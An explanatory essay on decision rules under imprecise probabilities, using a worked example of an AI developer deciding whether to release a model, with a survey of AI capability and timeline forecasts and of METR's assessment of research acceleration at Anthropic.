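# Choosing when to deploy AI under imprecise capability forecasts: decision rules and cautious tie-breaking

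## Why imprecise probabilities can leave a choice open

Decision theory's standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to assign a probability to each way things might be, work out how good each option is on average, and take the option with the highest average. The rule requires one definite probability for each possibility, which an AI developer deciding whether to release a new model often doesn't have. Its own evaluators and outside forecasters may give very different odds that the model can do something dangerous, and nobody may have good grounds for preferring one figure to the others. The developer can then represent its opinion by a range or set of probabilities, which decision theorists call imprecise probability. The range reflects what the developer knows more faithfully than a single number would, but the standard rule may no longer single out an option.

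### Expected utility and a worked example

States are the ways the world might be that matter to the choice, and exactly one of them is true. Options are what the chooser can do. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's standards, so each option has one utility for each state. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding five to each doesn't change which option is best.

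An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities in each state, weighted by the probabilities of the states. For an option f and a probability function p over states x, the formula is E(f) = Σ p(x) f(x).

In this illustration with invented numbers, a developer has finished a model. In state D, the model gives dangerous help that current safeguards do not stop, and p is the probability of D. If the developer releases the model now, it gains 10 without D and loses 10 with D. If it waits, it gains nothing without D and 5 with D, because the pause leaves time to find and fix the problem. If it makes a restricted release, for example to a small group of vetted customers, it gains 1.5 in either case. The available forecasts of p range from 0.1 to 0.6.

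| Option | Utility without D | Utility with D | Expected utility | Lowest, for p from 0.1 to 0.6 | Highest, for p from 0.1 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −10 | 10 − 20p | −2 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 5p | 0.5 | 3 |
| Restricted release | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The expected utility of releasing now is 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, or 10 − 20p, and the expected utility of waiting is 5p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, where each is 2. Releasing now is better below 0.4, and waiting is better above it. Since 0.4 lies inside the range, the developer should release now under the standard rule if it uses p = 0.2 but wait if it uses p = 0.5, and it has ruled out neither figure.

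A developer who used a single estimate would not notice the problem. At 0.35, the midpoint of the range, releasing now is worth 3 and waiting 1.75, so the developer would release. If it had used 0.45 instead, releasing now would be worth 1 and waiting 2.25, so it would wait. A shift of 0.1, well within the spread of the forecasts, reverses the decision. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) makes the same point with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The best bet changes at 40% and again at two thirds, so picking a probability just to get an answer makes the choice of bet arbitrary too.

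All these calculations assume, as Troffaes does, that the state is independent of the option chosen. In the running example, this means that whether D holds depends on the model and its current safeguards, not on what the developer then decides.

### Sets of probabilities

A decision-maker's credal set is the set of probability functions it has not ruled out for calculating expected utility. With only two states, one number fixes the whole probability function, so the developer's credal set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.6. With more states, it is a set of functions. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) uses the term only for sets that are closed and convex, meaning that they contain their own boundary and every weighted average of their members.

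The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares one person's opinion to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability function. Each member can calculate an expected utility for every option. An option's lower expectation is the smallest of the members' figures, and its upper expectation is the largest. The last two columns of the table show these values. In the running example, the developer needs to check only p = 0.1 and p = 0.6 to find them, because each option's expected utility is linear in p.

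Credal sets are also used in machine learning. Researchers can build one, for example, by running several models on the same input and taking the interval of probabilities they give to each class. But a set of probabilities does not determine a choice without a further decision rule, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) states explicitly.

One reason for a developer to keep the range of forecasts instead of averaging them is that an average hides how it was reached. An average of 0.35 might come from thousands of informative test runs, or from splitting the difference between one expert at 0.1 and another at 0.6. Many people treat such cases differently. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gives the classic demonstration, in which someone draws one ball at random from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or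 yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black, people very often bet on red. But when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize, they very often take "black or yellow".

No single probability function fits both answers. A person who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must think red more probable. In the other pair, yellow wins either way, so a preference for "black or yellow" means that the person must think black more probable. Both times, people choose the bet whose odds they know, which makes sense if they have a credal set in which the probability of red is one third and that of black ranges from 0 to two thirds. A bet on red is then worth $33.33 on average, and a bet on black anywhere from nothing to $66.67. "Black or yellow" is worth exactly $66.67, and "red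 or yellow" anywhere from $33.33 to $100.

Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people, including the statistician L. J. Savage, stood by their answers after seeing that these violated Savage's own axioms. Ellsberg attributed the pattern to what he called ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information and on whether the sources agree. He expected ambiguity in, for example, the results of research and development.

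The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that found this pattern less often than textbooks suggest. It also cites a rival explanation, in which people suspect that the person offering the bets has an advantage. But a developer's case for using a range depends more on the state of its evidence than on how most people bet, because everyone could bet on black and still not know how many black balls were in the urn.

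### Equal options and incomparable options

A "tie" between releasing now and waiting can describe two quite different situations, and tossing a coin may not be reasonable in both.

Suppose first that the developer knows p is exactly 0.4. Releasing now and waiting are then worth 2 each. If waiting earns a bonus of 0.1 in both states, perhaps because the delay saves a little money, it is worth 2.1 and becomes the better choice. Any bonus, however small, would break the tie.

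When p can again be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, waiting with the bonus has an expected utility of 5p + 0.1. The probability at which the two options are equal falls from 0.4 to 0.396, which is still well inside the range. Releasing now is better by 7.4 at p = 0.1, and waiting is better by 5.1 at p = 0.6, so the choice is still open. The bonus would have to exceed 7.5 for waiting to be better at every probability in the set. Options like these are incomparable, meaning that neither is better under every probability in the set and a small improvement to one does not settle the choice.

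Two options can have overlapping ranges of expected utility and still be comparable. If the 0.1 is added to releasing now instead, the improved version has expected utilities from −1.9 to 8.1, compared with −2 to 8 for the original. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the improved version is better at every value of p, so the choice between them is clear. The developer has to compare options at each value of p, which it can't do from the lower and upper expectations alone.

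Philosophers know the test with the bonus as the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to a hint by Savage in 1954 and illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. So the careers are not equally good. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) show that the argument depends on the premise that whatever is better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. A person could dispute that premise for careers, but it follows from simple arithmetic when options are compared by expected utility under a single probability.

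Indifference and incomparability lead to different behaviour. A developer that is indifferent between deploying and waiting would switch to waiting for any bonus, however small, while one that cannot rank the two options has no reason to do so. This is a reply to the old objection that the distinction is empty because whatever the developer does shows what it preferred, or at least did not disprefer. The philosopher Jon Williamson has pressed another objection, that incomparability leads to paralysis and therefore counts against using sets of probabilities in the first place. Paralysis is a practical problem for a developer that must decide by a release date, but it is a weaker reason to invent a single probability. Van Hees and colleagues argue that a choice between unranked options can still be rational, and a chooser can bring in other considerations when expected utility does not settle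 the choice.

### One unknown number, or none

Some critics of the small improvement argument reply that the options do have a ranking, but the chooser cannot tell what it is. The same could be true of the developer's range, since there may be a right value of p that the developer has not yet worked out.

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) distinguished two situations that the same set of probabilities can represent. A judgement is imprecise when the person is committed to one probability but has not pinned it down. The set from 0.1 to 0.6 is then a list of candidates, at most one of which is correct. A judgement is indeterminate when the person has adopted no single number, and every number in the set is permissible for working out expected utilities. Levi wrote that a person may decline to name a figure out of "a very clear and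 cool judgment" that the evidence would make any figure arbitrary, rather than out of confusion or a lack of self-knowledge. Most current writers use "imprecise probability" more broadly, to cover both situations.

The distinction affects what the developer may choose. Suppose a contract rules out waiting, so the developer must choose between releasing now and a restricted release. The restricted release is better if p is above 0.425. Now suppose the evidence is the same, but a regulator has ruled out full release instead, leaving waiting and the restricted release. In this case, the restricted release is better if p is below 0.3. Would it be reasonable for the developer to choose the restricted release in both situations?

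If the developer's judgement is merely imprecise, it cannot be right to choose the restricted release in both situations. There is one right value of p, and it cannot be both above 0.425 and below 0.3, so at least one of the two choices is a mistake, even if the developer cannot tell which. If its judgement is indeterminate, the developer may make both choices, because the restricted release is best under some permissible probability in each situation and the developer need not use the same probability in both. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, works through a case with the same structure, with two opposed gambles and a safe option that pays nothing. The same distinction applies to the urn. Someone with a single hidden probability for black should not bet on red in one pair and on "black or yellow" in the other, whereas someone whose judgement is indeterminate may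 do both.

Strict Bayesians, as Levi calls them, hold that a rational person is always committed to one probability function, and they think this freedom permits inconsistency. They are right that the developer's choices across the two situations do not reveal a stable ranking of its options, but Levi replies that the developer had no such ranking. When all three options are available, Levi and the strict Bayesians agree that the restricted release is never best, because at every value of p either releasing now or waiting is worth at least 2.

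The two readings also call for different remedies. A developer whose judgement is imprecise should examine more closely what it already believes, perhaps with help from someone skilled at eliciting probabilities. If the judgement is indeterminate, the developer has no exact probability to uncover. New evidence might narrow the range, but if it doesn't, the developer needs a standard besides expected utility, such as Levi's test of caution. Capability forecasts can be of either kind. A forecaster who says "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4" may just be unsure what she believes. A range from 0.1 to 0.6 that reflects disagreement among experts looks much more like indeterminacy, because there is no reason to think the developer is already committed to a particular figure within it.

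### When the range makes no difference

One option is often best across the whole range of probabilities, and the developer then does not need to resolve the disagreement among its forecasters. If the forecasts put p between 0.1 and 0.35, releasing now is best throughout, because it is worth at least 3, while waiting is worth at most 1.75 and the restricted release is worth 1.5. If they put p between 0.45 and 0.6, waiting is best throughout, because it is worth at least 2.25, while the restricted release is worth 1.5 and releasing now is worth at most 1.

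The range from 0.1 to 0.35 is fairly wide, but it settles the choice between releasing now and waiting because it stays below 0.4. The much narrower range from 0.39 to 0.41 leaves the choice open because it includes 0.4, though the stakes are small, since neither option can be worse than the other by more than 0.25. Across the full range from 0.1 to 0.6, releasing now may give up as much as 5 compared with waiting, and waiting may give up as much as 7.5 compared with releasing.

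## From AI forecasts to a set of probabilities

The choice between releasing now and waiting stays open only if the developer's range includes 0.4, so it matters how the developer sets the ends of the range. Forecasters disagree widely about AI, and few have forecast anything like D. Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some general level of ability, or how fast it is improving. To turn these into a range such as 0.1 to 0.6, the developer has to decide whose opinions to count and whether to combine them or keep them separate.

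### How far apart the forecasters are

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

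Their main reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave researchers access to internal data for the study. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide plausible range for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It wrote that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check whether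 the range should be narrower or wider.

METR's range also includes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Someone who puts the speedup at 1.5, which is well within METR's range, would disagree.

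Forecasters on larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

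Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is approximate because medians do not multiply exactly. The AI Futures forecast is 35–65% for what looks like a more demanding level of ability, more than a decade sooner. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered about six months before METR published. But people who have read METR's findings disagree too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, whereas AI Futures considers it likely.

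Definitions account for part of the spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, but a median of 2047 in the latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. The 2047 figure was for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even with the definition fixed, framing the question differently could move answers by ten to fifteen years. The review still found substantial disagreement among people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data.

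A developer therefore can't put all these numbers into one credal set, because a forecast for 2047 and another for 2116 may come from the same person with the same beliefs. The panel's dates of 2039 and 2065 describe how unsure the median expert is, not how much experts disagree, so the developer shouldn't treat them as a range of opinions. For the running example, the developer needs to ask each forecaster directly for the probability of D, which is the chance that this model gives dangerous help that its current safeguards do not stop.

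### How past forecasts turned out

If some forecasters had a clearly better record, the developer could drop the others. The largest test so far comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, in which 38 of 172 questions have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

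The four surprises, all in the same direction, are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent tests would be, because a single misjudgement about the general pace of AI could have caused them all. Experts also appear to have underestimated AI progress in more recent cases. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. In a study closer to the developer's question, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about human-caused epidemics. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

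Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. The forecasts in a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers did well overall. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds, but it hadn't.

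So the developer has some reason to distrust a very low estimate of D, but no good way to choose among the forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasts have no settled outcomes to check against.

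Success on other questions is weak support for a forecast about D, which is a less standard question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, which found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this carries over to less standard ones.

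### Ways to build the set

The simplest method is to include each forecaster's probability in the credal set. If five forecasters put the probability of D at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, the set contains those five values. The developer can also include every value between 0.1 and 0.6, which doesn't change the lower or upper expectation.

This method preserves a distinction that averaging loses. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the uncertainty within each expert's forecast and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation. For a yes-or-no event, the split is easy to calculate. If forecaster i gives probability pᵢ and the average is m, then

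m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The left side is the total variance of the event under the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the forecasters' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. With two forecasters at 0.1 and 0.6, the total is 0.2275, of which 0.165 is their own uncertainty and 0.0625 is disagreement. Two forecasters who both say 0.35 have the same total, but all of it is their own uncertainty.

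A second method adds one member to the set for each model, where a model is a procedure for turning data into a forecast. Lifland and colleagues compare several. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which experiments to run, gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertain parameters are treated. Extrapolating from what staff say about how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's own, more complex model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate. These dates fall on both sides of the end of 2027, so a decision that depends on whether the milestone comes before then would stay open if every model is kept, while averaging the dates would probably settle it.

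Different models can share a mistake. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) already had three ways to set the level at which AI takes over coding in their model: the length of tasks AI can complete, the speedup it gives programmers, and revenue. They had added the last two partly because people disagreed about how to extend the trend in task length, and different extensions could lead to vastly different predictions. Yet even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They now take METR's report to imply a speedup that large.

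An average of those forecasts would have stayed below 4%, and so would every probability in a credal set made from them, because neither can exceed the highest forecast. Keeping the forecasts separate stops the developer from hiding disagreement among them, but it doesn't correct an error they all share.

The third method puts ranges on the uncertain parts of a single probability model. The developer might write p = c × s, where c is the chance that the AI can give dangerous help and s is the chance that, if it can, the safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose c lies between 0.2 and 0.75 and s between 0.5 and 0.8, which are again invented numbers. The lowest product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the highest is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which gives the range in the running example.

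That range assumes that any value of c can go with any value of s. Suppose only two groups of evaluators have credible views. One thinks the model is probably not capable but the safeguards are weak (c = 0.2, s = 0.8), and the other thinks the model is probably capable but the safeguards are stronger (c = 0.75, s = 0.5). Their values of p are 0.16 and 0.375. Both are below 0.4, so on either view releasing now is better than waiting, and neither group holds the combination that produced 0.6. The developer has to ask whether someone could reasonably combine the two pessimistic values. If so, 0.6 still belongs in the set.

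Small uncertainties in a model's inputs can also produce large uncertainties in its output. Cotra reasons that if progress at Anthropic has doubled because of better algorithms, the rate at which researchers improve algorithms must have risen by a factor of about 2 to 3, because computing power also contributes to progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying researchers' effective labour by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9. If the exponent on labour is a instead of one half, a rate increase by a factor of g implies a labour multiplier of g^(1/a). Varying a from 0.4 to 0.6, an invented range, widens the result to about 3.2 to 15.6.

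Cotra's own estimate, which allows for new ideas getting harder to find, is about 10, though she calls it very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of 12. A developer that used only her central values would get a single estimate and would not see how much it depends on the exponent.

### When averaging settles the choice and the set does not

The five forecasters give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. The three below 0.4 would release now, and the other two would wait. The average forecast is 0.33, at which releasing now is worth 3.4 and waiting is worth 1.65, so a developer that averages the forecasts will release now.

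Suppose the developer consults two more evaluators, who both say 0.6. The average rises to 0.407, so the developer waits. The estimates still range from 0.1 to 0.6.

The developer must also choose how to average the forecasts. A common alternative to the ordinary mean is the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p). The developer multiplies the odds of all n forecasters together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

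| Forecasters | Kind of average | Pooled p | Release now | Wait | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Ordinary mean | 0.33 | 3.40 | 1.65 | Release now |
| Five | Geometric mean of odds | 0.30 | 3.99 | 1.50 | Release now |
| Seven | Ordinary mean | 0.41 | 1.86 | 2.04 | Wait |
| Seven | Geometric mean of odds | 0.38 | 2.39 | 1.90 | Release now |

With seven forecasters, the two kinds of average lead to different decisions. Averaging always gives an answer, but here the answer depends on which forecasters the developer happened to invite and on a choice of formula unrelated to the model.

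If the two newcomers reached 0.6 independently, from separate tests, the average should move, and it is a weakness of the set that it stays the same. Even a hundred independent evaluators at 0.6 would not shift a range that already ended there. If the newcomers had only read the same test results as the colleague who first said 0.6, they add nothing new, and the average counts the same evidence three times. The developer often won't know which case is closer to the truth.

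### One broad distribution or a set

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that experts disagree and that the evidence can't settle when AI will transform the world. He concludes that everyone should spread their probability over a wide span of dates. He argues that a narrow forecast gives too little weight to the chance that equally well-informed people see things more clearly. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks one could do a lot worse than mix the distributions of three experts who disagree.

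A single distribution makes planning fairly easy. Ord considers writing a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a quicker project were worth 70% as much as the book would be without that risk, he should write the book. For someone whose probability ranged from 5% to 50%, the book would keep between 50% and 95% of its value, so they couldn't rank the two projects.

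But a distribution that is broad over dates still gives precise probabilities. Ord's gives exactly one number for the chance of transformative AI within five years, and any single distribution gives one number for D, because D is a yes-or-no question. Spreading belief over possible values of p doesn't help either. The expected utility of releasing now is 10 − 20p, so averaging over p gives 10 − 20 × (the average p). If a developer has to decide at once, it will act the same whether it thinks every value between 0.1 and 0.6 is equally likely or knows that p is 0.35. If it can wait for evidence first, the spread may matter.

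The opposing view is that evidence often doesn't justify a best guess, as in Levi's cases of indeterminate judgement. Its defenders question how a developer could justify the weights for an average. If the developer has no grounds for saying which forecaster has weighed the evidence correctly, it seldom has grounds for giving one of them exactly 30% of the weight.

Equal weighting can give different probabilities depending on how the developer divides up the problem, so it isn't neutral. In the model p = c × s, the developer could take the middle of the final range, 0.35, or multiply the middles of the ranges for c and s, 0.475 and 0.65, to get 0.31. Both results are below the running example's threshold of 0.4, so the developer releases either way. But if the loss from releasing with D were 15 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to one third, and the developer would wait under the first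 method and release under the second.

People who prefer a single number object that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, and vague evidence probably doesn't fix an exact range any more than an exact number. But in the running example, the exact end matters only when it is close to 0.4. Moving the lower end from 0.1 to 0.08 doesn't change the decision, whereas moving a single estimate from 0.35 to 0.45 reverses it. When an end is close to 0.4, the developer should say that its decision depends on exactly where that end is.

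They also point out that precise forecasts often do well. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, which is a large gain. For questions like those in the tournament, which get clear answers within a few years, this is a good reason to pool. It is weaker for D, because no one has a record of settled forecasts about undetected dangerous abilities in new models, and medians can't correct an error that most forecasters share. A developer can accept the median as evidence, and perhaps narrow its range because of it, without treating it as the one correct probability. (The philosopher Adam Elga's argument that probabilities should be sharp rests on sequences of choices.)

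Sarma and colleagues take a position between these two, advising governments to use forecasts to pick out scenarios worth preparing for, and not as "point estimates to optimize around". They note that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. This works well when a government can make several preparations at once, but a developer facing a release date has to choose between releasing the model and holding it back.

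In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more radical criticism, arguing that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They wrote that we have no suitable collection of past events from which to estimate such a risk and no well-tested theory from which to calculate it, so we have only subjective judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with them about the risk but has some sympathy with their standard. Courts exclude even informative evidence, such as rumours about where the defendant was, because strict rules guard against bias. Science does something similar, and she thinks loosening the link between science and policy would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than well-made AI regulation.

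Cotra worries that AI may advance too quickly for scientists to reach a consensus in time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by her rough estimate scientists took about another eighty years to agree. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or switched tasks to avoid working without AI. Cotra still hopes scientists can agree on enough, soon enough, to support serious technical standards.

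Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about human extinction and government policy, and D is a much narrower question that the developer can partly test. Their doubt still applies to any part of p that rests on judgement alone. But a developer that rejects every estimate of D still has to choose, and must fall back on a default, such as releasing unless someone demonstrates danger or waiting unless someone demonstrates safety. That default has no better support than the forecasts did. Cotra's comparison with courts suggests a more modest use of strict standards, which is to decide which forecasts enter the set.

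### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

The most permissive standard allows any probability that the evidence has not strictly refuted. For D, that is nearly every probability from 0 to 1. Releasing now is then worth anywhere from −10 to 10 and waiting anywhere from 0 to 5, so comparing expected utilities can never settle which is better. Worse, the developer would have the same set of probabilities whether a model had passed or failed every test of dangerous ability, so forecasts would no longer affect the developer's decisions.

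A developer can drift towards this by consulting more people, since each new forecaster can widen the range but never narrow it. Suppose nine evaluators put D between 0.45 and 0.6, so that waiting is better on all their estimates. If a tenth says 0.05, the range becomes 0.05 to 0.6 and the choice is open again. If the developer averaged the estimates instead, and the first nine had a mean of 0.52, the tenth would lower it only to 0.47 and the developer would still wait.

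Discarding the most extreme forecasts is risky, because in AI the extreme forecasters have sometimes been right. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A set that covered only such views would have ended where METR's range begins. It seems safer to exclude forecasts for reasons unrelated to the number forecast, for example because the forecaster answered a different question, had not seen the test results, or could not justify the number.

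A developer may be more tempted to make the set too narrow than too wide, because a narrow set produces a decision. If the developer counts only its own evaluators, and their forecasts range from 0.1 to 0.3, releasing now is best at every probability in the set. If it also counted one outside evaluator who said 0.6, that would no longer be true. A developer that wants to release therefore has a reason to leave that person out, and it can do so without misreporting anyone's opinion. Recording whose forecasts will count before anyone has seen them would make this harder.

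A developer can roughly check whether its range of probabilities is wide enough by looking at how much individual forecasters change their estimates. Ord describes a forecast in which Kokotajlo put a 27% chance on AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about 2028. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave at least 35% to a very similar milestone before 2028. If a developer's whole range is narrower than one well-informed forecaster's recent change, the developer is probably too confident.

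*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not have learned from it that the company thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models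 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

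## Rules that remove options: E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance

A developer whose range for p runs from 0.1 to 0.6 can't say whether releasing now is better than waiting, but it may still be able to rule out some options. Decision theorists have three main rules for doing this, and they give different results for the restricted release in the running example.

### Three filters

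The strictest filter is E-admissibility, which is central to Levi's theory. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for the highest, under at least one probability function in the credal set. In symbols, f is E-admissible if the set contains a p such that

E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every available option g.

Maximality, which Peter Walley defended in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, is less demanding. An option is maximal if no single other option beats it under every probability in the set. So f is maximal unless there is some option g for which

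E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in the set.

Interval dominance is the most lenient of the three rules. It uses only the ranges of expected utility and removes f if another option's lower expectation is above f's upper expectation.

The philosopher Seamus Bradley notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that E-admissibility and maximality differ mainly in the order of "some" and "every". An option is E-admissible if, at some probability, it is at least as good as every rival. It is maximal if, for every rival, there is some probability at which it is at least as good as that rival, and this probability can differ between rivals.

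The restricted release is at least as good as releasing now when p is 0.425 or more, and at least as good as waiting when p is 0.3 or less. Neither rival beats it across the whole range, so it is maximal. But no p meets both conditions, so it isn't E-admissible. Releasing now is best up to 0.4 and waiting is best from 0.4 upwards, so both are E-admissible. Interval dominance keeps all three options, because the highest lower expectation is the restricted release's 1.5 and no option's upper expectation is below that.

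Two more invented options show the other differences between the rules. A bungled release is the same as releasing now, except that a poor announcement lowers the value to the developer by 0.1 in either state. A smaller restricted release is worth 1 in either state.

| Option | Range of expected utility | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −2 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
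| Wait | 0.5 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted release | 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bungled release | −2.1 to 7.9 | No | No | Yes |
| Smaller restricted release | 1 | No | No | No |

Interval dominance does not eliminate the bungled release, even though releasing now is better at every p. This is a good reason to think the rule is too lenient.

Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. If f is best under some p, no rival beats it at every p, so f is maximal. If f is maximal, then for each rival g there is a p at which f is at least as good. At that p, f's expected utility is at most its upper expectation and g's is at least its lower expectation, so g's lower expectation can't exceed f's upper expectation, and f survives interval dominance. Troffaes proves this and illustrates it with his six bets on a coin. E-admissibility keeps three of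 them, maximality also keeps a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and interval dominance keeps those four and a fifth bet.

For some ranges, all three filters remove the restricted release. This happens if the range starts above 0.3, because waiting is then always worth more than 1.5, or if it ends below 0.425, because releasing now is then always worth more than 1.5. A developer with a wider range has to decide which filter to use. If it then chooses the surviving option with the highest lower expectation, it will choose the restricted release under maximality and waiting under E-admissibility.

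### Applying the filters

With only two states, the developer can apply the filters by hand, because an option that beats another at both 0.1 and 0.6 beats it across the whole range. With more states, the usual tool is linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints.

Of the three rules, interval dominance needs the fewest calculations as the number of options grows, apart from one complication about E-admissibility discussed below. The developer finds every option's lower expectation, then compares the highest with the other options' upper expectations. For k options this takes 2k − 1 linear programs, according to *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021).

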